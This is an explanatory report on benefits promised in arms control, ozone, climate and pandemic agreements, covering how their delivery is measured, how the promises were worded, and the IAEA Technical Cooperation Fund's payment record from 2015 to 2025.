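# Promised Inducements in Arms Control and Environmental Treaties: What Was Delivered, and What It Implies for AI Benefit Clauses

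## What a treaty inducement is and how its delivery is measured

A treaty inducement is a benefit promised to a state so that it will join a treaty, stay in it or comply with it. The benefit is usually money, but can also be equipment, training, technology or medicine. Governments have attached such promises to agreements on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and pandemic influenza, and drafts of possible treaties on artificial intelligence contain similar clauses. A treaty can enter into force long before any benefit arrives, and measuring how much arrived takes some care because the money passes through many intermediaries.

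States offer inducements partly because no international authority can force a government to keep its word. Most legal scholarship on compliance deals with penalties, as van Aaken and Simsek (2021) point out in *Rewarding in International Law*, but rewards can solve two problems that penalties handle badly. One is unwillingness, where a state gains more from staying out or cheating than from complying, and other states offer it enough to change its decision. The other is incapacity, where a government would comply but lacks the money, staff or technology, which punishment cannot supply. A state that joined because of the inducement will compare what it received with what was promised, whereas for a state that lacked the means to comply, delivery is better measured against what compliance costs.

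Whether something is an inducement or a penalty depends on what the receiving state already expected. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, Baldwin gave the example of a man who expects a $200 bonus and gets $100. The payment has the form of a reward, but he experiences a loss. Baldwin therefore measured rewards and punishments from a baseline, the position the target expects to be in when the other side starts trying to influence it. This baseline changes over time. When a treaty opens for signature, an offer of assistance improves on what a poor country expected. Ten years later its ministries may have planned around the money, and by then withholding it is a punishment in Baldwin's sense. A shortfall in delivery can therefore leave a state feeling penalised for having joined.

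A security assurance is a promise not to attack a state, or to help it if someone else does. Some writers group such promises with inducements. For instance, a commentary from Uppsala University (2025) on the future of nuclear non-proliferation lists economic incentives and security guarantees together as things to pair with sanctions. Measuring delivery requires separating the two, because an assurance can't be totaled year by year and its worth becomes clear only in a crisis.

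An inducement differs from ordinary aid in the condition attached to it, and the channel that delivers the money is a poor guide to which of the two it is. In the 1990s Russia risked breaking the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, but it could not draw on the treaty's own fund because it did not count as a developing country. According to van Aaken and Simsek, the money came instead from the World Bank, the American and Danish governments and the Global Environment Facility, a general environmental fund. The Facility made further payments depend on favourable reports from the Protocol's implementation committee. Legally this money was outside the treaty, but it served as an inducement, and an account that covered only the treaty's own fund would miss it.

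### Five promises

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, promised that those able to would help others, especially developing countries without nuclear weapons, use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides much of this help through its Technical Cooperation Fund, and asks its member states to contribute to the fund voluntarily.

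In 1990, the richer parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would bear in complying with the treaty, and they set up the Multilateral Fund to do so.

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources combined. In 2015 governments extended the goal to 2025.

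The US Congress voted in 1991 to let the Defense Department spend money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union broke up, Washington offered this aid to Russia, and to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which it was pressing to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil and join the NPT.

In 2011 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which is strictly a resolution rather than a treaty. Under the framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses, and the companies that use WHO's laboratory network pay a yearly contribution. Manufacturers also sign contracts to supply vaccines, medicines or other goods during a pandemic.

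### The chain from promise to result

Eight steps lead from a promise to its effect: the legal text, the estimated need, the target, each payer's share, the pledge, the payment, the disbursement and the result. Delivery can fall short at any step.

The legal text sets out who owes what to whom, but often doesn't name a sum, so someone has to estimate the cost. Under the Montreal Protocol, an expert body called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel does this. Its terms of reference require a study that the parties can use to decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund for the next three years, a periodic negotiation that diplomats call a replenishment. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion.

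The target is a political decision, and the parties can ignore the experts. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that they approved a replenishment of $695 million in November 2026. At the IAEA, the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, sets the target on the recommendation of a smaller board. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) records a target of €98 million.

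Next, the target has to be divided among the donors, and each has to say what it will give. A pledge is a donor's stated intention to pay a given sum. The IAEA's *Report on Contributions Pledged to the Technical Cooperation Fund for 2025* (2024) invites delegates to bring their governments' pledges to an officer at a table marked "Financial Contributions". A week before the conference adopted the target, only 33 members had pledged.

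A country's share of a funding target, its pledge and its payment can differ widely. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) lists Spain's share of the 2024 target as €1,970,880, its pledge as €470,000 and its payment that year as zero. Such gaps are common enough that funds plan for them. Welch and Laub, in *Multilateral Funding Tracker*, estimate that about 8.5% of all pledges to the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, never became contributions.

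Disbursement means money spent on recipients, and it can trail payment into a fund by years while officials approve projects and sign contracts. The IAEA distinguishes "encumbrances", which are money tied up in obligations, from "actuals", which are money already spent.

The last link is the result, which is measured in a different unit. The IAEA counts experts deployed and training courses held. These outputs are useful, but a country that asked for radiotherapy wants to know whether its hospital now treats patients. The result is easier to state under the Montreal Protocol, because the treaty sets dated limits on how much of the controlled chemicals each country may produce and consume.

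"Delivered" can mean success at any of these links. In the same year, a finance ministry that has paid its full share and a fund that has spent all it received can both correctly say they have delivered, while the recipient may still be waiting for most of what it needs. Each promise therefore has to be measured at several links, though not every promise has all eight. The $100 billion goal had no agreed division among donors. In the Nunn-Lugar programme a single government pays, so there are no shares to set, and the sum Congress votes takes the place of a pledge.

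### Four ratios and an invented fund

Suppose experts estimate the need at 200. The parties set a target of 100, donors pledge 90 and pay 80, and by the end of the period the fund has spent 50 on recipients.

| Ratio | Question | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged/target | Did donors offer what the parties agreed? | 90/100 | 90% |
| Paid/target | Did the agreed sum come in? | 80/100 | 80% |
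| Paid/need | How much of the cost did payments cover? | 80/200 | 40% |
| Disbursed/need | How much of the cost has reached recipients? | 50/200 | 25% |

The fund received 80% of its target but met 25% of the need. The IAEA publishes the equivalent of the 80% figure, payments divided by the target for the year, as its "rate of attainment". This rate is a fair measure of whether members honour the target, but it does not show whether the target was adequate.

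Multiplying out the steps shows where the money went missing:

disbursed/need = target/need × pledged/target × paid/pledged × disbursed/paid

0.25 = 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.625

The largest loss in this fund happened before any donor had pledged, when the parties set the target at 100, half the need. If every donor had paid its full share of that target and the fund had kept spending at the same rate, disbursement would have risen only to 31% of need. A target of 200, with every later proportion unchanged, would have raised it to 50%. The 50% figure is generous, because donors may not pay the same proportion of a target twice as large, and governments may well have chosen the low target because they knew how much their parliaments would approve.

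The 30 that the fund received but did not spend may become carryover, which is unspent money from one funding period that counts towards the next. If the next target is again 100 and includes this 30, donors have to provide only 70 in new money, and adding the two targets together counts the 30 twice.

### Assessed, voluntary and indicative-share funding

How a fund sets each payer's share affects what a shortfall means. An assessed contribution is an amount that an agreed scale sets for each payer, who is expected or legally bound to pay it. UN Chief Executives Board's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024) describes the scale as mandatory. A voluntary contribution is an amount each payer chooses. According to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, voluntary money made up 68.4% of the UN system's income in 2024 and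 assessed money about a fifth. An indicative share is a published share of a voluntary target, which each state is asked but not bound to pay. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses indicative shares for its core fund, starting from the UN's scale of assessments and adjusting for each country's economic circumstances and past giving. By the end of 2023, 80 of its 193 members had contributed, 48 of them at their full share. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund works in much the same way, though the labels are not always kept distinct. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* lists Canada's payment as a "voluntary assessed contribution".

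States do not always pay their assessed contributions. The UN's regular budget, which relies on these contributions, ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion overdue, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

### Where the figures mislead

A low target makes payment look good. If donors pay all of the $695 million approved for the Multilateral Fund, paid/target will be 100%, but the money will cover only 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate of need. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about prices, technology and how fast countries act, and the panel's high figure is 38% above its low one. Where nobody has costed the promise, the two ratios with need in the denominator cannot be calculated, and it is better to leave them blank than to guess.

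Timing causes a different kind of error, because at the end of a year a contribution that will arrive in March looks the same as one that will never arrive. The IAEA's own tables give both €80.7 million and €81.4 million for members' contributions in 2020, probably because the higher figure includes money that came in after the year had closed. Late payment also harms the organisation waiting for the money, and a ratio that treats late payment as full payment omits this harm. UN officials told the General Assembly's budget committee in May 2026 that when members pay late, the Secretariat runs short of cash and underspends. The rules then require it to credit the unspent amount back to members, even where the money never came in, which reduces what members owe in later years.

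A loan can be counted at its face value or at the value of the gift it contains. Suppose a donor lends 100, to be repaid in one sum after ten years, with 2% interest paid each year. If the borrower discounts future money at 5% a year, the repayments have a present value of about 77, so the gift is worth about 23. Reporting the face value of 100 is also accurate, because the borrower did get the use of 100, which may be just what a power station needs. But adding the loan to a grant of 100 and reporting a total of 200 overstates what the donor gave up, which was about 123.

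The hardest quantity to establish is what donors would have given without the treaty, because no ledger records it. Promises of treaty money often require additionality, meaning that the money must come on top of aid that donors would have given anyway. In the invented fund, suppose that donors paid in their 80 but cut other aid to the same countries by 30. Every ratio in the table stays the same, but the recipients are better off by at most 50. Researchers can compare a donor's total aid before and after the promise, but that total also changes with recessions, wars and elections, so neither a fall in other aid nor a steady total proves whether the donor shifted the money.

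## How the promises were worded

Calculating a shortfall requires knowing what a government owed, and the five promises differ greatly in how specifically they define that. Climate finance has two sets of texts, because the 1992 convention created a general duty to pay and political leaders added a figure only in 2009. The table therefore compares six sets of texts on six points: who owes the benefit, what it consists of, how much is owed, by when, who measures delivery, and what happens if nothing is delivered.

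| Text | Who owes | What | How much | By when | Who counts | If nothing comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article IV(2) | All parties, with an extra duty for those "in a position to do so" | Exchange of equipment, materials and information; help with peaceful uses | No figure or formula | No date | No named body | No stated consequence |
| Montreal Protocol, Articles 5(5)–5(7), 10 and 10A | Parties outside Article 5 for money; every party for technology | Money and technology for compliance | "All agreed incremental costs", shared on the UN scale | Each budget period | Executive Committee and Meeting of the Parties | Recipient may notify, which pauses action against it |
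| Climate convention, Articles 4(3) and 4(7) | Annex II parties | "New and additional" money | "Agreed full" costs of reporting; "agreed full incremental costs" of other measures | No date | Donors report on themselves | Recipients' performance "will depend" on donors', with no procedure |
| Copenhagen Accord, paragraph 8; decision 1/CP.16 | Developed countries, jointly | Public and private finance | $100 billion a year | 2020 | Left to later guidelines | No stated consequence |
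| Influenza framework, section 6.14.3 | Companies using WHO's laboratory network | Yearly payment | 50% of the network's running costs | Every year from 2012 | WHO's Director-General | No stated consequence |
| US agreements with Soviet successor states | United States | Equipment, services and training | Ceilings for each project; a minimum for Ukraine in 1994 | No date for the total | US auditors, who check the recipient's use | No remedy if Congress votes no money |

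Annex II is the climate convention's list of richer countries, essentially the OECD's members in 1992. An Article 5 party is a developing country entitled to later deadlines and financial help under the Montreal Protocol. To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the chemicals the treaty first controlled.

None of the three treaties contains a sum of money. The American agreements include project ceilings, but the other sums are in a political accord, a footnote to a WHO resolution and a statement by three presidents, none of which has the legal force of a treaty.

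### "In a position to do so"

The NPT's promise is one paragraph long in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Parties "in a position to do so shall also co-operate in contributing" to its further development, especially in countries without nuclear weapons and with consideration for poorer regions.

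"Shall" makes this a legal duty, but the rest of the sentence defines it very loosely. The treaty does not say who decides which states are in a position to help, so in practice each government judges its own case. The duty is to co-operate, alone or through international organisations, and either a research reactor or a single training course would satisfy it. The paragraph does not mention the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, so a rich country that pays nothing into the fund but trains foreign engineers at home can argue, with some justification, that it is honouring Article IV.

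A state that does not receive the help it was promised has little recourse under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, but only if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government would struggle to argue that the cancellation of a radiotherapy project meets that condition.

The climate convention (United Nations, 1992) uses the same phrase as the NPT, but with a weaker verb. Under Article 4(5), other parties and organisations "in a position to do so may also assist" with technology transfer. The phrase limits a duty in the NPT, but this wording gives those parties and organisations no duty to assist.

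### "All agreed incremental costs"

The Montreal Protocol's original wording was much like the NPT's. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 5* gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the parties undertook to "facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits for them. Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, a student note in a law journal, points out that this general wording came with no mechanism for transferring money. Twenty-four countries signed, but India and China expressed strong reservations, and several developing countries refused to join until such a mechanism existed.

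The parties rewrote the promise in London in 1990. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) records that, a month before they met, the head of UNEP had proposed an interim mechanism for 1991 to 1993 that would cover "all agreed incremental costs". The treaty kept the phrase. Under the wording now in force, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 10*, the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties so that they can comply with the treaty's limits.

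Incremental costs are the extra costs of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory was about to spend $1 million on a new production line, and a line that avoids the banned chemicals costs $1.6 million. The incremental cost is $600,000. If the new line also saves $100,000 in running costs, the donors can argue that they owe only $500,000. Such arguments are why the promise refers to "agreed" incremental costs. The parties adopted an indicative list of the categories that count, such as converting factories, buying patents, training staff and retiring equipment early. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) includes the list.

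Other paragraphs of Article 10 limit how much the donors must pay under the word "all". The parties decide the fund's budget for each period and the percentage that each donor pays, starting from the UN's scale of assessments. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The donors as a group can therefore block a budget they think is too large, and the recipients can block one they think is too small. Article 10 also requires contributions to be additional to other transfers. If a country gets part of its agreed costs from another financial mechanism, the fund does not pay that part.

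The promises about technology were worded more softly. Under UNEP's *Article 10A*, each party must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Governments could hardly promise more, since companies own most of the patents.

Two years later the negotiators of the climate convention borrowed the idea of incremental cost. According to IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, a handbook for climate negotiators, developing countries wanted donors to fund "full" incremental costs, while donors feared writing a "blank cheque" and preferred "agreed" ones. Article 4(3) includes both words. In practice the promise of full funding applies only after the convention's financial mechanism has approved a project. The terms were more generous for developing countries' reports on their emissions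 and policies, where donors promised to cover the "agreed full costs" rather than only the incremental ones. For adaptation to a changed climate, Article 4(4) requires donors only to "assist" particularly vulnerable countries with the costs, which is a weaker promise.

The formula is also harder to apply to climate than to ozone. A wind farm's incremental cost over a coal plant, for example, depends on fuel prices, interest rates and whether the country would otherwise have built the coal plant. IIED notes that people have contested how the concept applies to projects. The climate convention also has no equivalent of Montreal's double majority for setting the budget.

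### "Mobilizing jointly"

Paragraph 8 of the Copenhagen Accord has the number and the date that Article 4(3) lacks. Developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" the $100 billion a year. (In another version of the text, they merely "support" the goal.)

"Mobilizing" money is broader than providing it. A government provides money when it pays from its own budget, but it can claim to have mobilised a private bank's loan if public money helped bring the loan about. In the same paragraph, the developed countries also promised to "provide new and additional resources" of nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012. The sentence about $100 billion uses neither "provide" nor "new and additional".

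"Jointly" means that the group owes the sum and no member owes any particular part of it. If the group reaches $80 billion, every government can blame the others for the missing $20 billion, and the text provides no way to settle the dispute. The sentence also sets a condition for the recipients, because the goal applies "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". A donor can therefore cite a developing country's poor reporting as a reason to withhold money.

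The Accord's legal standing was weak at first. Most negotiating groups in Copenhagen wanted the conference to adopt it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), but some developing countries objected that the process behind it had been closed and undemocratic. The conference therefore only took note of the Accord and attached it to the decision as an unofficial document. A year later in Cancún, in decision 1/CP.16, the conference recognised that developed countries commit to the goal. This put the goal on the convention's official record, but still as a commitment the donors had announced for themselves, and conference decisions generally do not bind states as a treaty does.

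### Companies and Congress

Under section 6.14.3 of WHO's influenza framework, manufacturers that use the organisation's laboratory network "will make an annual partnership contribution", and together these payments "shall be equivalent to 50% of the running costs" of the network. A footnote puts the running costs for 2010 at about $56.5 million, which makes the yearly total about $28 million. The footnote allows this total to change with the running costs. The Director-General, with an advisory group and in collaboration with industry, sets each company's share according to its "nature and capacities".

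The clause is precise about the total, but the companies did not adopt it. Member states adopted it unanimously, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*, and a resolution among governments does not by itself create a debt for a private firm. The framework allows a laboratory to be suspended for seriously breaching its terms, but section 6.14.3 contains no penalty for a manufacturer that doesn't pay. The wording on other benefits is weaker still. Member states "should urge" companies to reserve vaccine for developing countries and charge them lower prices, and manufacturers "may grant" licences.

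The aid for dismantling Soviet weapons rested on several documents. The 1991 law let the president spend up to $400 million after certifying that the recipient was committed to six things, including investing substantial resources of its own in the work and complying with arms control agreements. A 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia set out the purposes of the aid, and separate agreements capped the cost of each project. American obligations were subject to the availability of appropriated funds, so the United States would not have broken its promise if Congress had appropriated nothing. Ukraine obtained a minimum as well as caps, because a January 1994 statement by the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents put its share of the aid at no less than $175 million.

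An annex to this statement set much tighter terms for compensation from Russia. Within ten months, Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia. Because the two deliveries ran in parallel, either government could slow down if the other did.

### Duties that depend on payment

Among the treaties, only the Montreal Protocol has a procedure for a recipient whose donors fail to deliver. It starts from paragraph 5 of UNEP's *Article 5*, under which developing countries' capacity to comply, and their compliance itself, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial and technology articles. The negotiators chose the verb with some care. A 1990 UNEP draft still had two options in brackets, "be subject to" and "depend upon". "Be subject to" would have read as a legal condition, so that duties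 lapsed when payments stopped, whereas "depend upon" can be read as a statement of fact about poor countries.

Paragraphs 6, 7 and 9 turn the statement into a procedure:

1. A developing country takes "all practicable steps" and still cannot meet one of the limits on controlled chemicals.
2. It notifies the treaty's secretariat in writing that the cause is inadequate implementation of Articles 10 and 10A.
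3. The secretariat forwards the notice to all parties at once.
4. From then until the next Meeting of the Parties, nobody may invoke the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.
5. The Meeting considers the case, giving "due recognition" to paragraph 5, and decides what to do. It may extend the pause.
6. If consensus fails, the Meeting votes by the same double majority that governs the fund.

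These paragraphs pause the non-compliance procedure only until the Meeting, unless the Meeting prolongs the pause. Duval therefore goes further than the text in reading them as exempting a country whenever inadequate support caused its failure to comply. Prolonging the pause takes a majority of both groups, so the donors could vote it down. The pause also covers only the limits on chemicals, so a country cannot use it to excuse a failure to report its data. Even so, one government can put the donors' performance on the agenda of a meeting that all the donors attend, and donors know this when they negotiate the budget. A country can also invoke these paragraphs over an inadequate transfer of technology, which gives the loosely worded Article 10A the same backing as the promise of money.

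The procedure protects the recipient but has no consequences for a donor that has not paid. Whether such a donor is even in breach has been disputed. The United States argued that contributions were not a legal obligation, and in 1992 the parties failed to adopt a list of possible kinds of non-compliance, largely because it included unpaid contributions. Duval argues from the wording of Article 10(6) that parties outside Article 5 are obliged to contribute. The fund "shall be financed by contributions" from those parties, while in the next sentence contributions by other parties "shall be encouraged". If both groups were free not to pay, the drafters would have had no reason to distinguish them. This reading of the text is persuasive, but the question made little practical difference in the 1990s because the committee that examined non-compliance could only make recommendations to the parties.

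Duval argues that under general treaty law, non-payment would be a material breach, which allows an affected recipient to suspend the treaty, but only between itself and the defaulting donor. That remedy suits a trade concession better than an ozone treaty, because a country can't limit the effects of its emissions to one donor. A recipient can also withdraw after four years, with a further year's notice, but it would then face the Protocol's ban on trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties.

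Article 4(7) of the climate convention resembles paragraph 5 of the Montreal article, but it lacks the notification, pause and vote set out in the paragraphs that follow. It states that the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries carry out theirs on finance and technology. It is broader than the Montreal clause because it applies to every commitment under the convention. It also names development and the eradication of poverty as developing countries' overriding priorities, which gives them grounds for doing less even when they receive the money. The convention set them no numerical limits on emissions, so a procedure would have had little to suspend. Negotiators have used the sentence mainly as an argument. A draft of the Paris Agreement that the UNFCCC secretariat published in December 2015 repeated it in brackets, which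 mark disputed text. The final agreement has only a milder line, that more support will allow for higher ambition.

### The case for leaving things vague

Negotiators often choose loose wording deliberately. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal argue that weaker legal commitments are quicker to negotiate, require governments to give up less sovereignty, and suit problems whose consequences nobody can yet foresee. The compromise over "agreed full incremental costs" is an example. If either side had insisted on its own adjective, there might have been no finance article.

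Loose wording can also accommodate things the drafters did not know about. IIED traces the carbon markets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to two veiled references in the climate convention, written when most governments distrusted market mechanisms. The parties built on the convention's finance provisions in the same way, adding the Green Climate Fund in 2010. A fixed sum in a treaty would lose value to inflation, and correcting it would require a new ratification. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can instead set a new budget every few years by a decision.

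The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that vague promises can become precise, since its wording went from "facilitate" to "all agreed incremental costs" in three years. But the vague 1987 version mainly attracted countries that the aid was not meant for. Several of the intended recipients didn't join until the wording improved, which gave donors a reason to improve it. States that have already joined on vague terms no longer have that leverage. The NPT's parties have never amended Article IV. In the climate talks, a review of whether developed countries' emission commitments were adequate has been carried over from one agenda to the next since 1998, because the two sides could not agree on what it should cover.

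### Precision and obligation

"Strong wording" can mean that a promise is legally binding or that it is precise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) separates the two, defining obligation as how far a rule legally binds a state and precision as how unambiguously it defines the required conduct. Its third dimension, delegation, is the authority that states give to others to interpret and apply the rule. NPT Article IV(2) is high on obligation and low on precision. The $100 billion goal has little legal force, and although it gives an exact sum and date, it is only partly precise because nobody had defined what counted as mobilised. Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol is fairly high on all three dimensions.

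Chayes and Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), count ambiguous language among the main reasons why states fail to do what a treaty requires. They think most governments do not set out to cheat, but that each tends to adopt the reading that suits it when a text allows several. This is hard to test because states accept precise duties more readily when they already expect to meet them. The preamble to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) describes the magnitude of the funds needed as "predictable", which could not have been said of climate change in 1992. If donors later paid more reliably for ozone than for climate, the wording might be the cause, or the limited cost might explain both the wording and the payments.

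In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Linos and Pegram avoided part of this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding set of standards for national human rights institutions. States had had almost no opportunity to weaken the text, so its vague wording did not simply mark the points that governments disliked. Across 107 countries and 22 institutional safeguards, both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firmly worded standards closely, but authoritarian states ignored the flexible ones or put less effort into them. This suggests that firm wording can change behaviour even without legal obligation. However, none of the 22 safeguards required a government to send money abroad.

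## Nuclear assistance under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was sending nuclear experts to poorer countries almost ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Goswami, the official who set up the programme from 1958, writes in *Fifteen Years of Technical Assistance* that teams of five to eight staff and scientists first went to Burma, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand in 1959 to find out what each country could use. By the end of 1973 the programme had given 93 countries nearly $51 million in assistance. The IAEA's own resources covered 43%, the United Nations Development Programme 35%, and gifts in kind the rest.

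The treaty came into force in 1970 with little visible effect on what the programme paid for. Agriculture received 30% of the assistance in both 1969 and 1970, and the share for nuclear engineering and technology rose from 14% to 16%.

The programme became the main channel for Article IV's promise partly because it already existed, and partly because parties without nuclear weapons had to deal with the IAEA anyway, since the treaty requires them to accept its inspections. Governments can also point to the reactors and fuel their companies sell abroad, but nobody adds up those sales as deliveries under the treaty. The IAEA, by contrast, publishes what each member pays every year. The G-77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, calls the programme the "main delivery vehicle" for transferring nuclear technology.

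The programme belongs to the IAEA, not the treaty, so it serves the agency's members whether or not they have joined the treaty. India and Pakistan never joined, yet both host regional training centres in the agency's cancer programme, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2025). The programme is therefore a weak inducement to join the treaty.

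### From request to project

The IAEA plans projects in two-year cycles. It circulated its guidelines for the 2028–2029 cycle in February 2026, almost two years before the first projects can start (IAEA, 2026). Each country proposes projects based on a medium-term plan, and the IAEA Board of Governors approves the programme, normally in the November before the cycle begins.

The funding target and the projects follow separate timetables. The IAEA's resolution on the fund notes that the board recommended the €98 million target for 2025 in June 2023. The board approved the projects for that cycle several months later, so the target was not a total of their costs.

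Each member's indicative share of the target is based on the scale for the agency's regular budget, under a formula that the General Conference adopted in 1961 and later amended. In 2024 the United States' share was 25%, or €24 million, and the smallest shares were €960. The conference only "urges" members to pay, but many treat their share as an amount they owe. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports civilian nuclear development through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* announces a payment of €764,160, exactly Belgium's share for 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2024* lists as its expected result that Canada fulfils its "financial obligations" to the agency.

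The IAEA also charges recipients "national participation costs", a small percentage of the cost of their own projects. For a small country, this charge can be much larger than its share of the fund. In 2024 the IAEA billed Botswana €76,391 in participation costs, while its share of the fund was €13,440. Albania paid its full share of €7,680 but ended the year owing €71,812 in participation costs, nearly all of it from earlier years.

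The board also approves projects that have no funding. Diplomats call them "footnote-a" projects, after their mark in the programme document, and they wait until a donor funds them. Donors do so through extrabudgetary contributions, which are voluntary payments on top of their share of the fund, usually for a stated purpose. Belgium, for example, adds €250,000 for cancer research and nuclear medicine.

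The best-known channel for such money is the Peaceful Uses Initiative. The United States launched it in 2010 with a promise of $50 million over five years and asked other donors to match that sum. The Initiative can get a waiting project started quickly, but the donor chooses which project. The IAEA's ten-year table of resources gives extrabudgetary money as one total, so it does not show how much came through the Initiative.

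### The payment record

From 2015 to 2024 members paid between 92.4% and 98.7% of each year's target.

| Year | Target (€m) | Pledged (€m) | Paid (€m) | Rate of attainment | Extrabudgetary money (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 94.1% | 11.9 |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.5% | 18.7 |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 98.7% | 21.7 |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 92.6% | 17.2 |
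| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 97.7% | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 97.5% | 30.7 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 |

Over the ten years, members paid €828 million, or 95% of the €869 million targeted. Almost 90% of the €41 million gap was money that members never pledged. Governments paid 99.4% of what they pledged, but that figure probably overstates how reliably they kept their pledges, because some pledges seem to have been recorded only when the money arrived. Jamaica's pledge for 2024, for instance, was €37,261, exactly what it paid and almost five times its share.

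In 2024, 111 of the IAEA's 177 members paid at least their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The fund still received 95% of its target because of how the shares are divided among members, as the IAEA's list shows.

| Source of the 2024 shortfall | Members | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1 | €1,970,880 |
| Other members that paid nothing | 49 | €1,694,400 |
| Members that paid in part | 16 | €1,312,405 |
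| Less payments above the indicative share | 11 | −€151,925 |
| Total | | €4,825,760 |

Spain's unpaid share was larger than those of the other 49 non-payers combined. Of those 49, Chile, Iran, New Zealand and Colombia had the largest shares, and the remaining 45 had a combined share of €451,200, less than half a percent of the target. If Spain had paid in full, the rate of attainment would have been 97%.

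For the same reason, the fund depends heavily on the United States and China, which provided 41% of the money it received in 2024. The United States gets no technical assistance but has long been the leading donor, according to Iran Watch's *Report to Congress on Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997). If it had paid nothing in 2024 and every other payment had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to about 70%.

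In 2025 the IAEA's rate of attainment for the fund reached 99.6%, higher than in any of the previous ten years. On a target of €98 million, that means about €97.6 million had come in by the end of December. The G-77 and China, who reported the 99.6% figure to the board in June 2026, also noted "with concern" that the programme's total new resources had declined from the year before, as had the new extrabudgetary money within them.

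The IAEA's *Rapport sur les promesses de contributions au Fonds de coopération technique* (2025) reports that 86 members had pledged contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund for 2026 by 18 September 2025, the day before the General Conference was due to discuss the subject. This was fewer than half of the members, but governments can pledge later, so the count is weak evidence of how much they will pay.

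### Comparing the money with the need

The fund's target rose by 38% between 2015 and 2024, but more than half of that increase came in 2016. From 2016 to 2024, the target rose by 14% while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter, so it lost roughly a tenth of its buying power.

Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* reports that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024 with total resources of €135.4 million. That is about €900,000 per recipient on average, including extrabudgetary money. A single radiotherapy machine and the shielded room it needs can cost more.

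Nobody has published an estimate of the cost of meeting all the requests. The IAEA's contribution tables contain no total for footnote-a projects, and even that total would be too low, because governments that expect a refusal may not ask. The G-77 and China have repeatedly asked the IAEA to report how fast the number of participants and their demands are growing.

Two IAEA initiatives suggest that demand for assistance far exceeds supply. ZODIAC is a network for detecting diseases that pass from animals to people. By June 2025, 129 countries had designated a national laboratory for it, and Grossi counted more than 50 laboratories, or roughly two in five, that had received equipment and training. More than 90 countries had asked for help from Rays of Hope, the agency's cancer programme, and Grossi named three, Kenya, Malawi and Niger, as recipients of linear accelerators, the machines that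 deliver radiotherapy. Some of the others may have wanted only training or advice, so these numbers do not give a delivery rate.

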